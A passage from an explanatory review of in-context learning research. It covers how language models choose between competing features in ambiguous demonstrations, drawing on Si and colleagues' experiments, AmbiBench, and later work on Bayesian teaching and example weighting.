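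Davinci may also have used other features in the inference task because it could not tell whether one sentence implies another. When half the demonstrations favoured the standard inference label over its rivals, davinci's accuracy on that label rose from 31.9% to only 53.2%, about what guessing would give. In question answering, however, changing the labels from 0 and 1 to "no" and "yes" raised its accuracy on the standard label from 38.2% to 68.8%, so davinci could answer many of the questions but had not been using those answers to choose between 0 and 1.

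On toxicity, both models scored near 50%, which Si and colleagues interpret as no strong preference, but models that judge toxicity poorly would get the same score. None of their methods raised either model above 61% on toxicity, whereas explanations raised text-davinci-002 to 86.5% on the competing features.

### Replacing half the demonstrations

To test whether examples could override a model's default preference, Si and colleagues replaced eight of the 16 demonstrations with disambiguating ones. When length was the intended feature, for example, the new demonstrations included short negative reviews labelled 1 and long positive reviews labelled 0. Length then fitted all 16 labels, while sentiment fitted only eight, which is chance level. A learner with no preference between the two features would switch completely to length.

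The test gives two points on a dose-response curve, at mixing ratios of 0% and 50%. For reviews, the results were as follows.

| Rival to sentiment | text-davinci-002, 0% | text-davinci-002, 50% | Shift in log odds | davinci, 0% | davinci, 50% | Shift in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | 7.6% | 99.3% | 7.5 | 43.9% | 99.7% | 6.1 |
| Capitals | 1.6% | 43.8% | 3.9 | 8.0% | 56.5% | 2.7 |
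| "Food" or "nice" | 2.2% | 34.3% | 3.1 | 4.5% | 36.8% | 2.5 |
| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% | 3.1 | 1.6% | 64.8% | 4.7 |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.8 | 1.7% | 26.9% | 3.1 |
| Average | 2.7% | 39.6% | | 10.7% | 53.6% | |

*Accuracy on the rival feature at each mixing ratio. The average counts "food" and "nice" separately. The log-odds columns are calculated from the percentages and do not appear in the study.*

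With eight examples in the prompt, both models switched almost completely to using subject matter. Eight examples barely moved text-davinci-002 towards using final punctuation, even though every label in the prompt matched the punctuation and half of them contradicted the sentiment.

The middle of the table is harder to interpret because a model that stopped using sentiment and guessed would score about 50% on the rival. Scores of 43.8% and 56.5% on capitals therefore do not show that either model learned to use capitals. Only the scores on subject matter, and davinci's 64.8% on length, are clearly above 50%. The test included no ambiguous reviews, which could have shown whether the models were using the rival or guessing.

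A rival feature's starting score did not reliably predict how far it would move. Length, capitals and punctuation all began between 0.9% and 1.6% on text-davinci-002, but they ended at 23.9%, 43.8% and 2.0%, respectively. In the log-odds model, the same number of examples supplied about five times as much evidence for capitals as for punctuation. Features that concern what a text is about moved most in natural language inference too. Text-davinci-002 went from 34.1% to 75.7% on genre, from 39.2% to 51.9% on word overlap and from 27.3% to 40.1% on length. On negation it barely moved, from 34.7% to 35.4%.

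### What instruction tuning changed

After the replacement, text-davinci-002 still followed sentiment more often than davinci did (60.4% against 46.4% on average), but it had also started closer to 100%. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that instruction tuning makes a model less responsive to examples. Measured in log odds, text-davinci-002 moved further than davinci towards subject matter, capitals and the two words, and less far towards length and punctuation. Across all four tasks, eight disambiguating examples raised accuracy on the rival features by 21.1 percentage points for text-davinci-002 and 18.6 for davinci.

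The comparison cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Si and colleagues note that the two models also differed in their pretraining data. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) traces text-davinci-002 to code-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI built for writing code, so it was not just davinci with instruction tuning added. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the comments below it, OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7, and did not use reinforcement learning from human feedback, although many people had assumed it did.

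Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Spectrum Tuning*, testing the base versions of three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1) against their instruction-tuned versions. The tasks required a model to adapt to an unfamiliar source of data, for example by predicting a person's survey answers from their earlier ones. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. They tried three prompt formats for each tuned model and kept the best, so an unsuitable format is unlikely to explain the drop.

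By contrast, tuning raised accuracy on ordinary tests of knowledge and ability in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two, so the decline was specific to tasks in which the prompt has to override the model's priors. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may create strong priors that are hard to override with demonstrations, but they did not test this against their other explanations, such as too much training on questions with a single right answer. They also showed that fine-tuning does not have to cause this decline. When they trained the base models on long runs of examples, with each run drawn from one source, the trained models had lower loss than the base models on new multiple-choice tasks in 14 of 15 comparisons. None of these tasks set two named features against each other, so the results apply to davinci and text-davinci-002 only by analogy.

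### Examples against instructions, label words and explanations

Si and colleagues also tried three ways of naming the intended feature while leaving all 16 demonstrations ambiguous. For length, the first was an instruction to predict whether a review was longer than 40 words. The second replaced the labels 1 and 0 with "short" and "long". The third added an explanation after each demonstration's text, such as "The review is shorter than 40 words. Therefore, the answer is 1", which led the model to write a similar explanation before its own answer.

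The best method depended on the model. Averaged over all four tasks, disambiguating examples moved davinci furthest towards the rival features, by 18.6 points, compared with 15.6 for label words and 14.3 for explanations. Instructions moved it 2.4 points away from them. For text-davinci-002, disambiguating examples had the smallest effect, at 21.1 points, compared with 24.2 for instructions, 24.4 for label words and 33.8 for explanations.

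The averages hide large differences between features. These are the figures for text-davinci-002 on reviews.

| Rival to sentiment | No help | Eight disambiguating examples | Instruction | Label words | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | 7.6% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 73.6% |
| Capitals | 1.6% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 12.8% | 44.0% |
| "Food" or "nice" | 2.2% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 32.6% |
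| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% | 18.9% | 72.3% | 57.4% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 2.0% | 14.6% | 3.4% | 49.5% |

*The study prints 22.4% for label words on "food" or "nice" and 15.6% for the instruction on punctuation. Those figures do not add up to 100% with the matching scores for sentiment. The values here do, and they also fit the study's averages.*

Examples worked about as well as an instruction when the feature was subject matter, capitals, length, or the word "food" or "nice", but worse when it was punctuation. For length, two label words had a far larger effect than eight disambiguating examples. Label words had a much smaller effect for capitals and for "food" or "nice", possibly because the labels there were "yes" and "no", which do not name the feature and may suggest approval and disapproval.

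Si and colleagues take the success of label words and instructions as a sign that in-context learning works partly by task recognition. This fits the findings of Pan and colleagues. In Bayesian terms, naming a feature raises its odds before the examples add any evidence, which would matter most for a feature with a low prior.

The comparison does not show how many examples it takes to match the effect of an instruction, however, because it tested only one quantity of examples and one wording of each instruction. No prompt in the study combined the two methods, although an instruction might bring a model close enough to the crossover for eight examples to move it past that point.

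### Is a resisted feature disfavoured or undetected?

A model might keep following sentiment because it strongly favours sentiment, or because it can barely detect the other feature. More examples should eventually overcome a strong preference, but they would help little if the model cannot detect the other feature, because the labels would partly match sentiment and otherwise look almost random.

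*Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of small neural networks, distinguishes a feature's predictivity, the share of examples on which it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it. With half the demonstrations replaced, punctuation had a predictivity of 100% and sentiment 50%. Since text-davinci-002 still followed sentiment on 98% of reviews, predictivity did not decide the outcome.

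Research on training suggests that a feature's availability can affect whether a model uses it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier work in which image models trained with two equally predictive features usually came to rely on the one that was easier to decode from the network before training began. The models sometimes preferred an easy feature to a more predictive one.

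For text, researchers have measured availability with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A feature is more extractable if a probe needs fewer bits to encode it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied this method to GPT-2. In its sentiment tasks, the encoding lengths ranged from 107 to 907, so features can differ severalfold in how hard they are to extract. Si and colleagues considered this kind of measurement difficult to extend to in-context learning and did not probe their models. They do suggest that features such as word overlap resist every method because they are harder for models to recognise.

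The paper's own results are evidence against that explanation for several features. Davinci followed word overlap on 69.5% of inference items with no help, so at least that model could detect it. Text-davinci-002 reached only 23.9% on review length with eight disambiguating examples, but it reached 72.3% when the labels were "short" and "long", which it could not have done without detecting length.

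The clearest case comes from question answering, where the rival feature was whether a question began with a form of "be" or a form of "do". Eight disambiguating examples raised text-davinci-002's score on this feature from 20.3% to 31.1%. The model scored 99.9% when the labels were "be" and "do", so it could identify the question word, but the eight examples failed to make it use that feature reliably.

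*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) gives separate evidence that models can detect length. Schoch and Ji built ambiguous prompts in which one class contained only long texts and the other only short ones, and tested five open models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. On a paraphrase task and an inference task, accuracy fell on test items whose length did not match the examples of their class. The effect generally appeared at around eight examples and usually grew as the number rose to 32. In one test, a difference of about three tokens between the classes was enough to produce the effect.

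All the examples were ambiguous, since each carried its correct label. Bayes' rule can therefore explain why the effect of length grew with more examples only if the model predicted their labels more confidently from length than from meaning. This is plausible because both datasets contain deliberately difficult items and the models were small.

Schoch and Ji also found that demonstrations could counter a length bias learned in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 200 examples in which length and class coincided, then gave it 16 demonstrations with the opposite pairing. A short prompt can therefore counter a default, at least when the model learned it recently from a few hundred examples.

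For final punctuation, capitals and the two words, the question remains open. No method took text-davinci-002 above 50% on any of them. Explanations brought it to 49.5% on punctuation, which could mean that it used punctuation half the time, or that it had stopped using sentiment and gave much the same answer to every review. Davinci may also have given nearly every item the same answer on word overlap, where explanations brought it to 50.0% in inference and 50.1% in question answering. As printed, the explanations for capitals in the toxicity task give the same reason for both labels, so text-davinci-002's score of 52.0% there is not evidence of whether it can detect capitals.

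Starting scores don't settle this either, because Si and colleagues recorded only the more probable label for each item. A model that gave the rival feature's label a probability of 40% got the same score as one that gave it 0.01%. The preference against punctuation could therefore have been much stronger than the preference against capitals, even though both features started near 1%. Recording the label probabilities would have shown any such difference. A separate prompt containing only positive reviews, labelled by their final punctuation, would have shown whether the model could use punctuation when sentiment couldn't predict the label. Experiments on vision models face the same difficulty with faint visual cues.

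In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran a direct test of this kind, though with instructions instead of demonstrations. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individual autonomy over the interests of the group. They then instructed each model to answer everyday dilemmas from one side or the other. In separate prompts, they asked only which of two answers expressed a given side. This second task shows whether a model that gives the wrong answer cannot recognise the requested view or can recognise it but fails to follow the instruction.

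Both abilities declined together during training, and on most questions where the models failed to follow the instruction, they also failed to recognise the view. Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama model on recognition questions alone. Recognition and instruction-following both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the model largely kept its new default. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be simple transfer between them.

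This result makes it harder to separate "disfavoured" from "undetected". The models could recognise both sides before the training, so strengthening a preference had itself weakened recognition of the alternative. The result also shows that a model can have a default and still be almost completely steerable. A model that scores high for sentiment on ambiguous prompts may therefore still switch easily, as text-davinci-002 did with subject matter.

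### What two doses and sixteen examples leave open

The score on length was measured only at 0 and 8 disambiguating examples, so it might have climbed steadily between them or stayed flat and then jumped. With more than eight, it might have kept rising to 100% or levelled off. Separating the effect of the number of disambiguating examples from the effect of their share of the prompt would also take finer mixing ratios and prompts of different lengths.

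The two measured points only loosely constrain the crossover, as a calculation with the log-odds formula shows. The calculation is an illustration, not a finding of Si and colleagues, and it treats the share of reviews as a probability and keeps the mixing ratio at 50%. If evidence accumulates with no discount, text-davinci-002 would cross over to length at about 11 disambiguating examples and to punctuation at about 46. With α at 0.5, the crossovers come at about 15 and 270, and with α at 0.75, at about 29 and 9,000. All three curves pass through the same measured points. The choice of curve makes a modest difference for length, but for punctuation it determines whether a long prompt would work.

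The default might also change with more data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) studies supervised training using the minimum description length principle, under which a learner prefers the rule that gives the shortest combined description of the rule and the data. This can favor a simple but unreliable rule when data are scarce, and a more complex rule once there are enough examples that it shortens the description of the data by more than its own extra length. On partly artificial datasets, the theory accurately predicted which features the trained models would rely on at different amounts of data. If prompts work similarly, a preference measured with 16 demonstrations may not hold with 160.

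Three prompts per condition is also a small sample. With 1,200 test items, chance variation between items shifts a score by only about one or two percentage points, but an unusual set or order of demonstrations could shift it by much more.

OpenAI shut down both of the original models on 4 January 2024, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, so nobody can now repeat the study on them through OpenAI's service. There appears to be no direct replication on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest follow-up, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, scored only whether answers were correct, so it did not measure which rule the models followed by default or how hard it was to get them to use a different one.

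*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) tested stronger models on a looser analogue, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number and must work out the current rule only from being told "right" or "wrong". The rule changes without warning, and one measure is how often the player persists with the old one. On the easier version, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 completed all six rules and persisted with an old rule at a rate of 1% or less. Grok 4.1 Fast, also a recent model, completed one rule on average and persisted at a rate of 32%.

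The best of these models can evidently switch from one feature to another after a few contrary signals. But colour, shape and number are all easy to identify, and the model only has to abandon a rule it picked up a few turns earlier. Text-davinci-002 had to abandon a preference for sentiment that came from its training and use features as obscure as a final exclamation mark instead.

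## How people and models improve as examples are added one at a time

Si and colleagues measured each preference at only two points, with zero and eight disambiguating examples. In December 2022, Tamkin and colleagues had already recorded accuracy as the number of examples grew from zero to 20. They also gave their benchmark, AmbiBench, to people and compared both people and models with an ideal learner. All the language models they tested date from 2022 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones.

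### Six tasks in three pairs

In each AmbiBench task, one feature of a short sentence determines whether its label is X or Y. The six features come in three pairs, and every sentence has both features of one pair.

| Sample sentence | One feature | The other feature |
|---|---|---|
| The hiker is in the cave | Human or animal | Indoors or outdoors |
| She is in the museum with the rabbi | Religious or secular leader | "He" or "she" |
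| Christopher Nolan was not in the museum | Proper or common noun | Negated or not |

A program fills sentence templates from short word lists, such as ten animals and ten outdoor places. For each sentence, it picks the value of both features at random with equal probability. For each prompt, it randomly picks which feature determines the label and which value gets the letter X. Each prompt starts with an instruction to output X if the sentence contains a "[category withheld]", without revealing the rule.

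Each model received 720 prompts of 20 sentences, split between two layouts. The researchers recorded the model's prediction for each sentence given the labelled sentences before it. The 96 human participants, 16 for each feature, saw the sentences one at a time, typed X or Y for each, and then saw the correct answer. Each person did only one list, so nobody could apply what they had learned from one list to another.

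Tamkin and colleagues chose common categories of meaning and left out features such as full stops and capital letters, which might be much easier for people to represent than for models. The omitted features are similar to those that text-davinci-002 tended not to use in Si's experiments. AmbiBench therefore shows how quickly a learner chooses between two familiar features, but gives little evidence about obscure ones.

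### How quickly random examples remove the ambiguity

One of the published prompts begins with these five sentences.

| | Sentence | Noun | Verb | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The student was not in the restaurant | Common | Negated | X |
| 2 | Christopher Nolan was in the apartment building | Proper | Not negated | Y |
| 3 | The photographer has not been in the theatre | Common | Negated | X |
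| 4 | Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez could be in the film studio | Proper | Not negated | Y |
| 5 | Christopher Nolan was not in the museum | Proper | Negated | X |

After four sentences, X could still mean "common noun" or "negated". The fifth sentence has a proper noun and a negation and is labeled X, so X must mean "negated".

The first example can never settle the question, because the learner doesn't know what the letters stand for. Each later sentence has a one-in-two chance of keeping the two features paired as they were in the first. The probability that *n* examples still fit both features is therefore

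$$P(\text{still ambiguous}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

This calculation assumes that the two features vary independently and that the letters are assigned at random, both of which are true of AmbiBench. The probability that both features still fit all the examples is 1 in 8 after four examples and 1 in 16 after five. On average, it takes three examples to show which feature determines the letter.

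The ideal learner in the study guesses until the examples rule out one feature, then answers perfectly. Its expected accuracy after *n* examples is 1 − (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>, for *n* of at least 1. But a learner can do better. If "The photographer is in the restaurant" has the label Y, then "The student is in the museum" must also be Y, because both sentences are about a human indoors. A learner can answer half of all new sentences this way even while the rule is unknown, so the highest possible accuracy is 1 − (1/2)<sup>*n*+1</sup>.

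| Examples seen | Chance that both features still fit | Study's ideal learner | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

*Calculated from the way AmbiBench constructs its prompts. The last column is an original calculation, not a figure from the study.*

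The two ceilings differ noticeably only for the first few examples. By the eighth example, ambiguity accounts for less than half a percentage point of error, and any other errors come from the learner.

Both ceilings are for a learner that knows which two features to consider and trusts every label. A person reading about students and restaurants might also consider sentence length, the noun's first letter or whether the place serves food. With 64 unrelated rival features instead of one, a learner would need 11 examples instead of five to reduce the expected number of rivals that still fit the labels to 1/16. A learner that allows for labelling mistakes, or discounts later examples as in the log-odds model, would also need more examples.

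The features vary independently, so about half the sentences in a long prompt break any pairing between them. The curve therefore cannot show the effect of a different mixing ratio.

Unlike feature accuracy, AmbiBench's score covers every sentence, so a learner that consistently used the wrong feature would get about 50%, the same as one that guessed. An accuracy of 80% could mean a model found the right feature in 60% of prompts and guessed in the others.

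### People against the models of 2022

Tamkin and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves and describe only their ranking in the text. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did best, and both it and its successor, text-davinci-003, significantly outperformed people. People did about as well as two base models, AI21's Jurassic-1 Jumbo (178 billion parameters) and OpenAI's curie (6.7 billion). OpenAI's other models did worse, and T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on many written instructions, stayed near chance even in the layout that suited it better. Every model fell considerably short of the ideal learner.

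The smaller curie model reliably beat the 175-billion-parameter davinci, so size alone did not make models learn from fewer examples. Training on human feedback data greatly improved results at davinci's scale but made them worse at curie's, so it did not consistently help either. The decline at curie's scale fits the one that Sorensen and colleagues later found in instruction-tuned open models. Even the smallest models always answered X or Y by the end of the prompt, so the smaller models' low scores did not come from misunderstanding the format.

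Davinci's poor result is surprising because the same model switched almost completely to using subject matter in Si's study. One possible reason is that a full review contains many clues to its subject, while an AmbiBench sentence may contain only one relevant word. Si and colleagues also corrected for any general tendency towards one label, but Tamkin and colleagues describe no such correction.

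The ranking of people and models reversed in a separate test, where the instruction named the feature. They saw two labelled sentences that fitted both features, then labelled a third for which the two features implied different labels. People scored perfectly on all but one of the six tasks. Text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 came close, and the other models did poorly. People could therefore recognise the features easily, and their difficulty with the 20-sentence lists was working out which one mattered.

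Models could also use a rule they couldn't state. The researchers gave 20 examples to text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, then asked them to name the withheld category. The models sometimes succeeded, especially for religious leaders and proper nouns, but struggled with the other features. Asking a model which rule it is following is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on sentences where the rules give different answers.

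A more practical test suggests that one well-chosen example can be enough to change which feature a model uses. Tamkin and colleagues showed text-davinci-002 two commands for creating online storage, both for people with Japanese names and both using a data centre in Japan. Given a new name, the model sometimes kept the Japanese location and sometimes changed it to match the name's apparent origin, most often for White American names. After a third example, with a name of the same origin as the new name, the model was nearly always right on other names of that origin. The added example only had to overcome a mild preference, since the model had already used both locations without it.

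### Limits of the human comparison

Tamkin and colleagues warn against reading their result as "superhuman performance". Their participants were paid online workers from one platform who may have become tired or distracted over 20 sentences, though most took four to eight minutes and did not seem to be guessing. They also needed some guidance that the models did not get, because people in pilot runs had given up in confusion or frustration.

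The human sample is also small. With 96 people, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. For a single feature, with 16 people, the margin is roughly 20 points. The overall ranking is therefore more reliable than any comparison on one feature.

People may have had a strong default of their own. In the test with two ambiguous sentences and no named feature, people scored 100% when negation was the intended feature, compared with 50% expected by chance. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially noticeable to people, though not to the models. The whole test had about 50 participants spread over six features, so around eight or nine people probably saw this version. The chance of eight people all guessing correctly at random is 1 in 256.

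People who favour negation should get almost every answer wrong when the proper noun determines the label, because the sentences are of the same kind. Tamkin and colleagues do not discuss that score, although it would directly test their explanation. If the preference is real, the number of examples people need depends on which feature is intended, as it does for models.

### Later comparisons with people

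No one appears to have published a rerun of AmbiBench on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later study of hidden rules, *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025), adapted an older experiment in which people learned the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy" from labelled shapes. The rule could be as simple as "blue" or as complicated as "blue or small, but not both", and learners saw the right answers after each set of one to five objects.

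Across four experiments, language models matched human behaviour at least as well as the best existing Bayesian models, which build rules from a fixed set of logical operations, but the two kinds of model made different predictions about which rules people infer. Loo and colleagues also cite earlier findings that rules with more complex logical operators take proportionally more evidence to learn, for both symbolic systems and neural networks. AmbiBench's one-feature rules are therefore an easy case.

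*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compares people, models and an ideal Bayesian learner on a harder task. An assistant recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user wanted. The user's choice depends on hidden preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Even a perfect learner cannot always identify the user, because there are 624 possible users and five choices among three flights have only 243 possible outcomes.

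| Learner | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Ideal Bayesian learner | 58% | 81% |

*Accuracy on new sets of three flights, where guessing gives 33%. People saw only 48 of the 624 simulated users.*

The ideal learner gained 23 percentage points between the first and fifth rounds, while people gained eight and most of the models gained less. Extending the interaction to 30 rounds did not meaningfully improve the models' results, so slow learning alone does not explain their small gains. According to Google Research's summary of the work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Price is then the default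 feature, and repeated evidence against it has little effect. All these models are now old, and the ones with known sizes have at most 70 billion parameters.

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) compared six models with an ideal reference on a numerical prediction task. With no description of the task, error fell as demonstrations were added, except that Phi-4's error under heavy noise rose slightly, from 20.3 with 32 demonstrations to 20.4 with 64. In one condition that included a description, four of the models, including Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B, did worse with two demonstrations than with one because they overreacted, shifting towards the demonstrations more than the reference did.

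### Training a model to need fewer examples

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether the number of examples a model needs is fixed by the task or changes with training on other tasks. They fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts, each containing 4 to 20 labelled sentences, from four of the six tasks. They then tested it on the remaining pair of features, which had not determined any label in training, and repeated the experiment for all three pairs.

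After fine-tuning, the models matched text-davinci-002 on all three pairs. Over the first eight examples, they even appeared to outperform it, which closed part of the gap to the ideal learner.

A control experiment used the same kinds of sentences but let only one feature vary within each prompt. For example, a prompt's sentences might include both humans and animals but only indoor places. This training produced no improvement, so practice with the layout, letters and vocabulary cannot explain the gain. In the control prompts, a model never had to choose between two varying features, so it could not learn from examples in which they conflicted.

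The result shows that the number of examples a model needs depends at least partly on its training. The ambiguity of the examples sets a minimum, and training can bring a model closer to it. Davinci may have learned to give more weight to how sentences are paired with labels, or merely to treat a broad category of person, place or wording as the likely basis for the answer. The unseen tasks used new features but similar sentences, so the experiment does not separate these explanations. It also did not test whether the training would help a model overcome a strong default such as sentiment.

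Tamkin and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002 learned to handle ambiguity in much the same way. OpenAI's training data included some instructions with a few examples, and some of these may have been ambiguous. OpenAI did not release the data, so this remains a hypothesis.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar effect on the flight task, and its size depended on the training answers. They trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B on the flights that users actually chose, and another on the ideal learner's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds. After five rounds, the first copy reached 61% and the second 76%, compared with 37% before training. The advantage carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping for real products online. A correct answer in the first round is partly luck, because the user has revealed so little. The ideal learner's guess reflects the evidence so far,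 which may be why training on it worked better.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined what the two kinds of training had changed inside these models. The copy trained on the ideal learner's recommendations agreed with that learner 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on users' choices. The original model's agreement was close to chance, which is one third. Shuffling the order of the earlier rounds did not significantly change either trained copy's agreement.

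Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes on the models' internal activations to recover estimates of the user's preferences from both trained copies. The copy trained on users' choices held more information about those preferences than it used in its recommendations. Transferring the other copy's internal estimates into it made it agree more closely with the ideal learner, though still less closely than the other copy did. Training therefore improved both what the model inferred from the examples and how it used what it inferred. A model that needs many examples may be weak at either step.

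These gains can extend beyond a single template. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model write thousands of scenarios with sparse evidence, such as judging a player's strength from a few match results. They turned each scenario into a small program that calculated the probability of every answer, then trained two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on those probabilities. The 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3, became much more accurate on patterns of evidence absent from its training. After training on sports alone, it also improved on healthcare scenarios.

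Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model, had larger errors on these problems than the untrained Llama 3 model. The scoring partly depends on assumptions built into each program, so some of Gemini's errors may be reasonable disagreements with those assumptions. But the fine-tuned models also moved closer to human judgements, which did not come from the programs. Zhang and colleagues tested how models estimate uncertain quantities, not which of two features they use, so their result supports the AmbiBench finding only indirectly.

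## Prompts that mix ambiguous and disambiguating examples

Long AmbiBench prompts contained many disambiguating examples, but real prompts may contain very few. If nearly all of a user's film reviews are positive and nearly all the restaurant reviews are negative, perhaps one review in ten will show that subject matter decides the label. The other nine might have no effect, dilute the evidence from the tenth, or strengthen the model's default.

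A model can behave very differently at the two extremes. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had to pick one number from a pair. Demonstrations such as "[2, 5]: 2" and "[4, 3]: 4" fit both "pick the even number" and "pick the first number". Given only these, the model scored 0% on picking the even number. It scored 94% with the same number of demonstrations when some were like "[3, 4]: 4", which rule out "pick the first number". Fewer experiments cover the range in between.

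### Seven ambiguous examples in ten

Some English verbs, such as "put" and "spread", have the same form in the present and the past. The example "put: put" therefore fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while "make: made" fits only the past tense. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) used such verbs to vary the mix of examples in prompts for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters.

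With ten demonstrations, the model gave the correct past tense 99% of the time when none of the verbs were ambiguous, 98% when three or five were, and 95% when seven were. With three demonstrations, it was correct 96% of the time with no ambiguous verbs, 98% with one, and 66% with two.

At a given prompt length, adding ambiguous verbs lowered both the number and share of disambiguating examples. But Bakalova and colleagues also tested shorter prompts with no added ambiguous verbs, so their results can be used to compare prompts with the same number of disambiguating examples but different shares.

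| Disambiguating examples | Accuracy on their own | Accuracy with ambiguous examples added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 66% (2 added) |
| 3 | 96% | 95% (7 added) |
| 5 | 93% | 98% (5 added) |
| 7 | 96% | 98% (3 added) |

Adding ambiguous examples made no clear difference in any row. The share of disambiguating examples predicts accuracy poorly. One disambiguating example out of three gave 66% accuracy and three out of ten gave 95%, although the shares are almost the same. On this task, high accuracy required more than one disambiguating example, and beyond that the mix hardly mattered.

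The result has limits besides the size of the model. Each score comes from only 100 test verbs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, and most scores are too close to 100% to show a small benefit or harm. Bakalova and colleagues also scored only the model's top-ranked answer, so they could have missed a large fall in its probability.

The default was also weak. After a single example, the model gave the past tense 62% of the time, whereas eight examples barely moved text-davinci-002 from using sentiment to using final punctuation. Ambiguous examples might do more harm when the evidence is just strong enough to override the default.

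### How a few examples outweigh the rest

Gemma's internal representation of a disambiguating example also includes information from the ambiguous examples before it, and this altered representation overrides the ambiguous examples. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced these representations with ones from prompts that had no ambiguous examples, accuracy in a pared-down version of the network fell from 90% to 46%. The same kind of replacement for the ambiguous examples caused no significant drop.

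An example's influence therefore depends on the other examples in the prompt. When the experimenters cut the connections between examples, so that the model had to process each one separately, three disambiguating examples gave 84% accuracy on their own but only 56% alongside seven ambiguous ones. With the connections intact, adding ambiguous examples did not cause this drop.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* extends this work to six open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and five tasks, including past tenses, translation into French and capitalisation. The experimenters used about two ambiguous examples for every disambiguating one. They wanted enough ambiguous examples to create a real conflict, and enough disambiguating ones to keep accuracy away from its minimum and maximum. They also found that this ratio made shifts of attention easier to measure. The number of examples doesn't always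 divide by three, so the disambiguating share in the prompts they illustrate was two in five or three in ten.

Each prompt came in two arrangements, with the disambiguating examples in different positions. Later examples tended to influence the models more than earlier ones. The published summaries average over the two arrangements, which controls for position but doesn't measure its effect.

The experimenters extracted a function vector, an internal signal that represents the task, and added it to a prompt with no examples. The main score measured whether the model then performed the task, rather than its ordinary accuracy on the mixed prompt. A high score means that the mixed prompt produced a clear internal representation of the intended rule.

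Letting examples exchange information usually improved that representation. In 149 of 180 combinations of model, task, prompt length and arrangement, this exchange contributed at least five percentage points through at least one of two routes inside the attention mechanism. It did so in 42 of 90 combinations for ordinary tasks without ambiguous examples.

The improvement came mostly from a shift in attention toward the disambiguating examples. In the ten-example prompts on past tenses, three examples were disambiguating, so an even split would give them 30% of Gemma 2 2B's attention to the examples. They received 32% when the examples were isolated from one another and 61% when information could pass between examples.

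The function vector was also close to a weighted sum of the signals from the individual examples. If all examples in a five-example prompt counted equally, the two disambiguating examples would have 40% of the total weight. Their share, calculated from the weights published for Gemma 2 2B, was 69% to 92% on the five tasks, compared with 46% to 57% when the examples were isolated.

A proof in the same paper suggests why training might produce this behaviour. In a simplified one-layer transformer that has to identify one of two tasks, the best solution always gives ambiguous examples less attention than disambiguating ones.

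If larger models work the same way, ambiguous examples should weaken the effect of the disambiguating ones less than they do in the version of the log-odds formula where every example adds to the discount. They would still weaken it somewhat, since the seven ambiguous examples received 39% of the attention.

### Wholly ambiguous and wholly identifying sets

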